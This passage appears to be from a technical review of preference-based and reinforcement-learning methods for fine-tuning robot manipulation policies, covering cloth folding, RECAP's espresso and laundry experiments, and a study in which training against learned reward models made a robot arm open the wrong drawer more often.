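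| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

RKO scored higher than imitation in all nine tasks, but DPO scored lower in four, although Moletta and colleagues write at one point that the preference methods consistently beat imitation. RKO's average lead over imitation was 0.13, about two and a half times the standard error from the variation between attempts. The lead is therefore probably real, though this calculation leaves out chance variation in training. The difference between RKO and KTO could easily be due to chance. In their own statistical test, the team counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success and estimated the probability that RKO is better than imitation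 at 87 per cent for trousers and 70 per cent for sleeves.

The methods also need enough data. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser fold, RKO did worst of all, and the arm often strayed into situations unlike its training data. The problem disappeared with larger sets. Across the study, most failures began with a badly angled gripper or a wrong first move that led to an unfamiliar situation, and they were more common when both arms had to coordinate.

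The arms did have to run during training. The team first collected 40 of the preferred demonstrations. For the other 20, they ran a policy trained on those 40 and had a person take over, which supplied examples of recovery from the policy's mistakes. To protect the hardware, they covered the table with a layer of sponge and ended an attempt if an arm hit it, if the arm reached a pose in which its joints could no longer move it in every direction, or if recovery had become impossible.

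### Learning from the moment a person takes over

The cloth study had demonstrations of a style nobody wanted. Most robots lack such demonstrations, and matched pairs of preferred and rejected motions are hard to collect because actions change the scene. Once an arm has knocked over a cup, someone has to put everything back before the arm can try a different action from the same starting point. GRAPE, a method Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, tuned policies on whole successful and failed runs. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, object that GRAPE needs paired runs under the same conditions, which they consider infeasible outside the laboratory.

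Xia and colleagues instead take their labels from human interventions. A person watches the robot work and takes over with a hand controller when it gets into difficulty. The ten actions before the takeover count as undesirable, and everything else, including the correction, counts as desirable. Ten actions last half a second at the 20 actions per second used for the demonstrations. The rule is crude because the real mistake may have come earlier, but it takes no labelling time. Xia and colleagues built on the KTO loss because it uses single good and bad labels.

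Xia and colleagues applied the method to OpenVLA, a large vision-language-action network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA outputs each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. This makes probabilities easy to compute, but a slightly wrong token counts the same as a very wrong one. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the tokens back into movements and measure their distance from the recorded action. They give more weight to desirable actions that the model's output is still far from, and to undesirable actions that it is still close to.

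For each real task, the team trained a base policy on 100 demonstrations and then collected 20 runs with interventions. The main task was to pick up a square part and fit it over a stick. They tested this task in normal conditions and with a changed stick position, tablecloth or stick colour. They also tested two other tasks, Hang and Put. Each method had 20 attempts in each of the six conditions.

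The new method succeeded in 83 of 120 attempts in total, compared with 67 for a version of GRAPE's training adapted to the same data, 56 for the base policy, and 52 for a policy that imitated both the demonstrations and the intervention runs. The improvement over the base policy is too large to be due to chance, but the lead over the adapted GRAPE is less certain. Changed surroundings were still a problem, and with a brown tablecloth instead of the white one, success on the fitting task rose only from 10 to 30 per cent.

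A comparison in simulation supports the worry about pairs. Xia and colleagues trained DPO on artificial failures, made by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. DPO averaged 37 per cent over four tasks, below the base policy's 40.5, while their method averaged 48. They attribute DPO's result to the lack of real mistakes in its training data.

Training runs in batch rounds because the robot must run its current policy to produce the interventions. The person watching was also the safeguard, so safety depends on that person's reaction time. The labels depend on it too, because a late takeover may leave the actual error outside the ten actions.

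### Preferences without people

*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gets matched pairs by scoring actions without carrying them out. Its vision-language-action model proposes several short action sequences for the same recorded image. A second network, called a world model, predicts an encoded version of what the camera would see after each sequence. Each sequence is scored on how close the prediction is to the goal image and, with half as much weight, how close the actions are to those in the human demonstration. The higher-scoring sequence becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, without a person judging either sequence.

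The two parts of the score compensate for each other's faults. The world model learned from limited data, so its predictions can be wrong, and scoring by closeness to a demonstration penalises good alternatives. In simulation, scoring by the final goal image alone reduced success at moving one object near another from 78.7 to 73.9 per cent. Hung and colleagues think this is probably because the arm also had to avoid obstacles, which a score based only on the goal does not account for.

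The physical tests used a Galaxea A1 arm, which was not in the model's original training data. After fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 74 of 130 attempts (56.9 per cent) over 13 tasks. After DPO it succeeded in 91 (70.0 per cent). The labels for DPO used the camera image a few moves ahead as the goal. With labels based on the final image, the success rate was 61.5 per cent, and with labels based only on closeness to demonstrations it was 57.7 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on the choice of label. The rate of grasping a wrong object fell from 16 to 12 per cent overall, but on one task with three other fruits in view it rose from two attempts in ten to five.

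These physical results come from the version that outputs tokens, whose probabilities can be computed exactly. The flow-matching version had performed worse with so little data from the new arm. The evidence that the approximate loss works for NORA-1.5 therefore comes from simulation, where success rose from 77.9 to 82.8 per cent on one set of tests and from 94.5 to 95.0 per cent on another. All training used fixed data, so the robot was needed only for the original demonstrations and the tests. Hung and colleagues describe no limits on the arm's force or workspace.

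In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) also compute labels automatically. They score each moment of a run by how far it has progressed through the stages of a demonstration, then prefer the clip in which more progress is made. An earlier version preferred the clip with the higher total score, which could favour clips from late in a run even if nothing happened in them. On a simulated lifting task, the starting policy succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. Training on labels from the total scores lowered this to 32 per cent, while training on labels from the progress within each clip raised it to 96.7. The method also used 500 unsupervised runs per task. At a 40 per cent success rate, about 300 of those would be failures, which matter little in simulation but would be a serious burden on a physical arm.

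### Asking for a score on each criterion

The freeform method of Torne and colleagues instead asks people for a separate preference on each criterion. It still uses a reward model, so it isn't DPO. Annotators can also call two recordings equal on a criterion, and the team then drops that label. Annotators wrote their own criteria only for the toast task. The team fixed the criteria in advance for folding shorts, setting a table and placing a cube in a bowl.

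The policy learns by imitation from every recording, good or bad, with the scores included in its instruction. For shorts, the text names the task and then lists ten scores, such as 2.2 for the quality of the first fold and −0.5 for the third. Zero is the average of the recordings, and one unit is a standard deviation. The policy thus learns what behaviour goes with what scores, and at run time the operator asks for high ones. (Advantage conditioning, a related technique, supplies a single score.)

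On the Franka arm, the method's success rates were 94 per cent for setting the table, 81 for the cube, 70 for the toast and 55 for the shorts. A version trained on about as many labels, but with single overall preferences, succeeded on the toast only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for imitating the demonstrations and successful runs. Training on answers to a poorly posed question can therefore work less well than using no preferences. In the table task, policies trained only on success or failure put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

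Separate scores also let an operator combine qualities that never occurred together in the recordings. In one simulated task, the recordings showed a nut placed quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. When asked for speed and the right peg, the policy took about 253 steps, while the version with single preferences took 392. However, a request for an unusual combination of scores can take the policy outside its training data. Torne and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the scores remains an open problem.

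The labels for the four physical tasks drew on 928 robot runs, some of them in batch rounds. One of the criteria for the shorts task was "damage to the environment". Requesting low damage makes harmful motions less likely if the reward model has learned this criterion well, but it cannot prevent them the way a fixed limit on force or position can.

### When some of the labels are wrong

People misclick, get tired and disagree with one another, so some labels are wrong. DPO is sensitive to these errors because its loss gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy contradicts most strongly, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. Vatsa and colleagues designed RoDiF to reduce the effect of wrong labels. It treats each label as ruling out every policy that favours the rejected motion. A single wrong label can then rule out the right policy, so RoDiF looks for a policy that agrees with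 most of the labels and may violate a set fraction of them, γ.

Each pair contributes σ(x) to the training objective, where x is positive if the policy agrees with the label, and training increases the sum over all pairs. When a policy strongly disagrees with a label, for example at x = −4, DPO's loss, −log σ(x), has a slope of magnitude 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The slope of σ(x) at the same point is only 0.02, so the pair barely affects training under this objective. KTO's loss flattens out in the same way. This limits the effect of wrong labels that the policy strongly contradicts, but also of correct ones.

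All five RoDiF tests took place in simulation. As in the cloth study, the labels came from the type of behaviour, such as passing an obstacle on the left, rather than from people comparing runs. The researchers then reversed some of the labels at random. In the obstacle task, the original policy took the preferred side about 20 per cent of the time. Training with RoDiF raised this to 88 per cent with correct labels and 84 per cent with 30 per cent of them reversed. In a sorting task, the original policy followed the preferred order 23 per cent of the time, which rose to 38 per cent with correct labels and 33 per cent with 30 per cent of them reversed. Standard DPO performed about as well as RoDiF with correct labels but fell behind as the share of reversed labels grew.

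These tests are easier than learning from real labels in at least two ways. The obstacle task paired each of 20 preferred runs with each of 20 rejected ones, so every run appeared in 20 labels, and with 30 per cent of labels reversed, about 14 of those 20 were still right. Random reversals also tend to cancel out, whereas a person who mistakes fast motions for careful ones keeps making the same error. For two of the five tasks, the team also adjusted γ to suit the error rate, which they knew because they had introduced the errors.

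A policy trained on correct labels about style can still fail at the task itself. In one task, pushing a hollow box into position, the trained policy pushed from the preferred side in 90 per cent of attempts but got the box into position in only 12 per cent.

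## A robot that makes coffee and folds laundry, improved from success marks and corrections

People can also label whether a robot finished the job, which a label about style doesn't record. In RECAP, a method the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, people mark each whole run as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over from the robot partway through. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used RECAP to train a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. π∗0.6 is the vision-language-action model that controls the arms.

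Raters judge each run separately on several measures of quality, which the team combines into a single mark. This differs from pairwise preference, where a rater watches two runs and picks the better one. Unlike a comparison, the mark has a fixed meaning, but it is very coarse. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so a 200-second fold gets one mark for 10,000 commands.

### From one mark to a tag on every action

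RECAP first turns the mark into a reward for each step of the run:

reward = 0 at the last step of a successful run

reward = −C at the last step of a failed run, where C is a large constant

reward = −1 at every other step

In a successful run, the rewards from any moment to the end add up to minus the number of steps left. A second network, the value model, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. Its prediction averages the outcomes of similar situations, so a situation that often ends in failure gets a low value even if the successful runs from there are short.

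The purpose of the value model is to find the action that caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's own account, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee grounds. A robot that picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle will struggle to fit it into the machine later. A good value model lowers its prediction at the mistaken grasp, well before the run fails.

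The team scores each action by its advantage, which compares the robot's progress over the next 50 steps, or one second, with what the value model expected. With V for the predicted value,

advantage = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value model predicts 1,000 more steps, so V is −1,000. If one second (50 steps) later it predicts 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If it predicts 950 instead, the robot is on schedule and the advantage is 0. If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250.

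An action gets a positive tag if its advantage is above a threshold and a negative tag otherwise. Amin and colleagues generally chose the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from each round of practice was tagged positive. For five actions with advantages of 50, 20, 0, −40 and −250, a threshold of 10 would tag the first two as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they raised the threshold so that only about 10 per cent was tagged positive. Because the threshold is set relative to the data, the best actions in a batch of poor runs still get a positive tag.

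### Training on everything, running on "positive"

The policy learns by imitating all the recordings, including the failures. During training, the model's input tags each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, the tag is always positive. This method, called advantage conditioning, is similar to that of Torne and colleagues, but it uses a single score where they put several separate scores into their robot's instructions.

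The effect on the policy follows from Bayes' rule. If I stands for a positive tag, then

π(a | s, I) = π_ref(a | s) × P(I | s, a) / P(I | s)

where π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the recordings. Suppose that in some situation 90 per cent of the recordings show a slow grasp, which earns the positive tag 30 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent show a quick one, which earns it 90 per cent of the time. Overall, 0.27 + 0.09 = 36 per cent of the actions are positive. A policy running on the positive tag will use the quick grasp 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 per cent of the time, up from 10. A grasp that nobody recorded stays at zero, as it does under the penalty for leaving the data.

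During training the team leaves out the tag 30 per cent of the time, so the same network can also act without one. By comparing the network's outputs with and without the tag, the team can favour better actions more strongly, raising the ratio P(I | s, a) / P(I | s) to a power β. With β at 2, the quick grasp in the example reaches 50 per cent. Amin and colleagues warn that high settings drive the arms towards the extremes of what they have learned and can make their movements too aggressive, so the team relied mainly on the threshold. They set β to 1 by default and to between 1.5 and 2.5 where that helped.

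### Corrections always count as good

When a person takes over, RECAP tags all of that person's actions as positive without using the value model, which still tags the robot's own actions in the same run. It does this because a correction shows the robot how to get out of a situation it could not handle. Amin and colleagues consider the rule reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they admit that taking over is disruptive, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections do little to improve speed.

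Later studies show that the assumption sometimes fails. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), one operator repeatedly took over from recorded robot failures and was unsuccessful in 11.2 per cent of attempts. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks. People tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while rather than after a single bad action. According to a separately trained value model, their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations and did not consistently bring the task closer to completion. Some of the gap probably reflects different strategies, such as grasping an object from the other side.

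The problem is worse on a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes operators who hesitate, pull the hands back or need time to adapt to the robot's posture after taking over. A policy that imitated these corrections did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and often hesitated too. ROVE therefore places a penalty of 500 steps at the point where the operator starts making steady progress. This lowers the value of everything before that point, including the robot's moves that made the takeover necessary. RECAP's reward has no such term, so if raters mark a rescued run as a success, it penalizes the moves that led to the rescue only for the time they added.

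Over three rounds, ROVE raised the success rate from 45 to 80 per cent for wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for putting bread into a toaster. Its average over the two tasks was also higher than RECAP's. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which uses ordinary robot arms, still follows the older rule of tagging every human-controlled action as positive, although it trains the policy only on successful runs.

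### Coffee, laundry and boxes

The robot had two six-jointed arms with simple grippers, and three cameras. Before practice, π∗0.6 trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of the task itself. The table shows what practice added. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task and time limit | Practice runs | Throughput | Final success |
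|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Up by half over the two rounds | Above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Box assembly, 600 seconds | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Doubled, after falling in the first round | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

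Amin and colleagues report that practice cut failures by about half on the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso. The company says the success rate for espresso more than doubled. If the final success rate was above 90 per cent, failures would have fallen from over half of attempts to under a tenth, a much bigger improvement.

The accounts of the longest run differ too. The paper reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the company reports a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. In other long runs, the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home over more than two hours and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show endurance under realistic conditions, but a failure rate can't be calculated without a count of failed attempts.

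Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways to train a policy on the same practice data, using the task of folding T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recordings but gives more weight to high-advantage actions, which in effect discards much of the data. It produced a fairly reliable but slow policy. Proximal policy optimisation directly changes the probability of each action according to its advantage. It normally needs a steady supply of fresh runs, and here the team had to restrict it to very small changes to keep it stable. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on the policy from before practice.

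These results support the tagging, but they don't show how much the success marks contributed, because all three methods used advantages from the value model. Li and colleagues recommend training again with wrong rewards as a control. Here that would mean shuffling the tags, which Amin and colleagues did not try.

### Folding with the collar up

One experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a single recurring mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table in the same position. The team chose that position because the policy trained on demonstrations often folded the shirt with the collar facing down from there. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up.

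After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot worked quickly and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A fold that left the collar down now counted as a failure, so the value model could learn to lower its prediction when the shirt was heading towards that result, and the actions responsible would get negative tags. No one had to write a rule about collars or mark the moment a fold went wrong. The method depends on some runs already ending with the collar up, because the policy can only shift towards behaviour in its recordings.

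It is less clear whether success marks alone eliminated the bad fold. The main text presents the result as reinforcement learning without corrections or further demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous runs for this experiment and another 280 and 378 with corrections, which also brings the total above 1,200. If the final policy was trained on those corrections, people had shown it how to avoid or repair the bad fold. Either way, the test covered one shirt in one starting position, and the team did not report whether the habit also disappeared with other clothes.

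### Practice, supervision and safety

RECAP does all its training offline. After collecting a batch of runs, the team retrains the value model, recalculates the tags and trains the policy without moving the robot. Both networks restart from their pretrained versions each time, which the team found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. But each round needs new runs, so the robot still makes mistakes physically between updates. If every run lasted the full ten minutes, one round of box assembly would take 160 robot-hours.

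Some practice runs were fully autonomous. In others, an expert watched and could take over, partly to prevent catastrophic failures. People also marked the outcomes and reset the scenes. The team used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot had become nearly as fast as the experts and taking over was hard. This is a problem for safety as well as training, since a person who can't take over smoothly may act too late.

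Amin and colleagues do not describe any limits on force, speed or workspace, any collision detection, or how far people stayed from the arms. The robot may well have had such safeguards, but readers cannot tell which of them its record depended on, and this matters because it works with hot drinks and in people's homes. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for maintenance and repairs but give no count of breakages or injuries.

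The reward subtracts a point for every step, so a fast, forceful movement that succeeds earns a higher advantage than a slower, gentler one. Success marks can correct for this only if raters mark rough runs as failures. In the coffee task, dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counted as a failure, but the published criteria for the other tasks concern the finished result and the time taken.

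### Larger fleets and cheaper labels

*SOP* (2026) used RECAP to update the policy while the robots were working, but kept the value model fixed. *SimPT* (2026) identified a weakness in the tags that arises because the value model scores the same runs it trained on. If the model has memorised how a run ended, it can predict the failure from the first frame, so its prediction may not drop when the mistake happens. On a real task of plugging in an Ethernet cable, with 1,672 training runs, a version designed to reduce this problem solved all 18 test scenarios that standard RECAP solved and made more progress overall.

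Physical Intelligence moved from separate specialist models to one general model. Its *π0.7* (2026) claims the same performance as fine-tuned specialists. The Decoder, in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, reports that the comparison covers tasks with laundry, espresso and boxes, and that the training data again includes failed and slow attempts, with notes on their quality and speed.

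Other groups tried to get more improvement from the same amount of human work. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One corrected the robots remotely from a virtual-reality station, while the other walked among them, reset the scenes and called for takeovers with a portable keyboard. A model called VLAC-CUT then divided each autonomous run into segments of progress, idling, failure and recovery. The policy trained on the original demonstrations, the corrections, and only the progress and recovery segments of the autonomous runs.

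Unlike RECAP, HELP discards the bad segments, because Zhai and colleagues had found no reliable way to use them as negative examples with their type of policy. They also cut up successful runs, because a robot that imitates whole runs full of mistakes and recoveries will learn the mistakes too. The table compares final success rates with and without the selected segments. Within each round, both versions started from the same policy and used the same number of corrections.

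| Task | Before practice | Corrections only | Corrections and selected segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Loading a microplate reader | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Moving four test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Setting up a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

The extra segments helped on every task, but Zhai and colleagues did not test the same runs uncut, so the comparison doesn't show that the cutting was responsible. VLAC-CUT was also trained on a dataset with 375,172 annotated progress points, and that much labelling is worthwhile only if the model can serve many tasks. The model is much better at recognising progress than setbacks. On a measure of how well a model ranks changes, where 100 is perfect, it scored 96 for steps forward and 39 for steps back. The next best model scored 22 for steps back.

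*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) went further and dropped corrections once the starting policy was ready. Operators only marked runs as successes or failures, reset the scenes and watched for safety. When a run fails, the system takes up to three seconds of video from just before the end, finds similar moments in successful runs, and trains more often on what the robots did there. On packing a phone and its accessories into a box, 96 robots raised success from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 attempts on two other robots. One round of the team's own version of RECAP reached 75.0 per cent. That may undersell RECAP, which also lost ground in its first round of box assembly. (Official RECAP code was still unavailable when the researchers behind *RePO-VLA* (2026) submitted their work in 2026, so they too had to use a reproduction.)

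The choice of successful moments was essential. In a smaller test with 16 robots, the policy succeeded in 86.7 per cent of runs with the search for similar moments, but only 64.2 per cent when it imitated all successful runs equally, which was worse than before practice. The 96-robot session produced 9,834 runs in about seven working hours. The team logged 30 faults, mostly in computers and networks, and a new fault event occurred every 22 minutes on average. The team published no comparable count of dangerous movements or of times an operator had to stop a robot.

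## A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

RECAP and the fleet experiments relied on people to mark whether each run had succeeded. General reward models could do this instead, because they score a video of any task against a written instruction. Their scores are now good enough to train real robots, but a policy can also learn to exploit the models' mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this in *CRITICHACK* (October 2026) with an arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training against a learned reward made the arm somewhat better at the task, but it also made the arm fail by opening the drawer above nearly three times as often.

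### Two reward models for many tasks

Robometer, a network released in March 2026, takes a video and an instruction. For each frame, it estimates how much of the task is done and the probability that the task has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which is better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*ROBOMETER*, 2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

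A program ranked the videos in each training comparison, with no human judgment. It placed an expert demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a video that matched the instruction above a video of another task, and a normal video above one with a section played backwards. Comparisons make failed runs usable because a failed run is clearly worse than a demonstration, even though it is hard to say how much progress it had made at each moment.

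The team tested how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means chance. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64.

RoboReward, the main competing model, scored 0.50 at best. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained it to rate whole videos from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out. On test videos with human-checked ratings, the larger version, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models.

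Researchers have used both models to train physical robots. Practice with RoboReward's marks raised a WidowX arm's success from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. When a person marked success instead, the arm reached 75 and 90 per cent. On a different arm, Robometer raised success at one task from 20 to 85 per cent in 45 minutes or less, while RoboReward reached 55. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to RoboReward often giving full marks for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, which reinforced those actions. They considered Robometer less prone to this error.

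### Training in simulation, testing on the arm

Luo and colleagues tested that reliability on a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The task was to get the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres open. Their starting policy, a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts. In another 14.1 per cent, it failed and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, which the team called a wrong-object failure.

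Each training run then adjusted the policy over 5,040 simulated attempts. After each attempt, the reward model received eight frames of video and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The reward was Robometer's success probability in some runs and RoboReward-8B's score in others. In control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer was actually open in the simulator. The simulator also determined the outcome of every test, so an error by a reward model could not cause a miscount.

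The team then ran some of the simulation-trained policies, with no further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each trial started with the middle drawer closed and the upper one open to the same mark. The table gives rates after training, based on 512 test attempts per policy in simulation and 120 physical trials per row.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Arm: success | Arm: wrong drawer |
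|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% | not run | not run |
| True completion | 31% | 16% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered video (explained below) | 31% | 16% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In simulation, training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training against RoboReward-8B raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6, while training against true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs and in three repeat runs on a second machine.

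On the arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer and failed in 29 of 120 trials, compared with 12 of 120 for the policies trained on true completion. The difference is 14.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25). Each of the three Robometer policies made at least 9 such errors in 40 trials, while the other three made at most 5 each. Success also rose under both rewards, but based on the physical trials alone, the rise under Robometer, from 13 successes to 21, could be chance. An earlier physical test, with one policy per reward and 40 trials each, had found results in the same direction but was inconclusive.

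The experiment is evidence about learned rewards in general, including those learned from people's preferences, and the failure shouldn't be blamed on preference labels. The reward in these runs was Robometer's success probability, which it learns from frames marked as finished or unfinished. Robometer also trains on comparisons, but a program generated them. RoboReward-8B, which was trained without comparisons, led to the same behaviour.

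### Why the usual checks passed

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it separates successes from failures, and then that success rises during training. Lee and colleagues found support for the first check in simulation, where a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of policies trained with it.

Robometer passed both checks. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850, where 0.5 would be guessing. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and successes outscored those with probability 0.914. Against the wrong-object failures, the probability was only 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average:

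(352 / 424) × 0.914 + (72 / 424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The easy failures dominate this average so heavily that it would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success.

The second check passed because success did rise. Lee and colleagues' correlation was also about success, so the drawer result doesn't contradict it. Nobody would have noticed the other change without counting each kind of failure separately.

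Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so it could tell drawer opening from other tasks. But with "open the top drawer", it scored attempts that had opened the middle drawer higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a small margin, with scores of 4.91 and 4.83.

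Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Robometer's mismatched videos came from anywhere in a huge collection, so it could probably reject many of them by the type of action or the scene alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

The weakness also affects the training recipe published with Robometer, which ends an attempt as soon as the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a simplified version of the drawer experiment, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73 per cent of successes. Policies trained on the recipe's reward opened the wrong drawer about as often as those trained on the success probability alone.

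### How both outcomes can grow together

Reward exploitation normally suggests a policy that has found something scoring higher than the intended behaviour. The drawer policy didn't need that. Take an invented case in which the wrong drawer scores slightly lower than the right one, and apply the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty, which multiplies each share by exp(reward / β) and rescales. With β at 0.5, the result is:

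| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 10% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 26% |
| Wrong drawer | 10% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 22% |
| Neither | 80% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 52% |

After training, the robot opens the wrong drawer more than twice as often, even though the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly. The average reward before training was 0.23, and both kinds of drawer opening scored far above it, so both became more common and attempts that did nothing useful became rarer. When training is gentle (β is large), an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average reward of everything it can replace.

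In this example, the danger depends on how weak the starting policy is. If the rewards stay the same but the policy starts out opening the right drawer in 80 per cent of attempts, the wrong one in 10 per cent and neither in 10 per cent, the average reward is 0.72. The wrong drawer's reward of 0.7 is slightly below that, so its share falls from 10 to 9 per cent. Luo and colleagues' starting policy failed in more than four attempts out of five, which left many low-scoring attempts for training to replace with higher-scoring ones.

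If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, success rises and then collapses as β falls and training pushes harder. With the table's rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 swapped, the right drawer's share is 27 per cent when β is 0.1 and below 1 per cent when β is 0.02. A developer who stopped early would see only the rise. Luo and colleagues observed the collapse in a simplified experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into the diffusion policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

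Each test used the same random seeds before and after training, so individual attempts could also be compared. In five runs from a second starting policy, among attempts that had first failed in some way other than opening the wrong drawer, 302 succeeded after training and 189 opened the wrong drawer. Only 45 attempts went from success to the wrong drawer. These counts fit the explanation well.

The formula predicts the size of the changes less reliably, because it only reweights what the policy already does, while training can produce new behaviour. For Robometer, with β set to match the observed gain in reward, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, but the average rise over all eight runs was 10.2. For a different reward, it predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, but the measured rise was 15.5.

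### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues put the explanation to a stronger test by checking whether it could be used to predict where the problem would appear. In their simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. A wrong stack therefore took the place of a right one, so it mattered which of the two scored higher.

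Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. With a nearly red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and right ones 0.55. Before training, the team committed to the prediction that training would increase wrong stacks in this arrangement but not in two others. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement. In the other two they fell from 18 per cent to zero, and success reached 88 and 84 per cent.

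Developers can use the same reasoning to check a reward model before training. They collect one batch of attempts from the starting policy, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training with that reward is likely to make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts from video. The check gives a clear warning for the Franka arm, where Robometer's scores for videos of the starting policy averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

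The check was right in all nine studies where the team tried it, and in seven the team made the prediction before training. The nine studies are not very independent, though, because they cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy.

Someone also has to think of the wrong action in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to give a usable average. Choosing what to compare that average with takes some knowledge of the policy. In one of the harmless stacking arrangements, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison used in the drawer task would have raised a false alarm. The correct comparison was with successful stacks, which averaged 0.73.

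### Putting the other objects back

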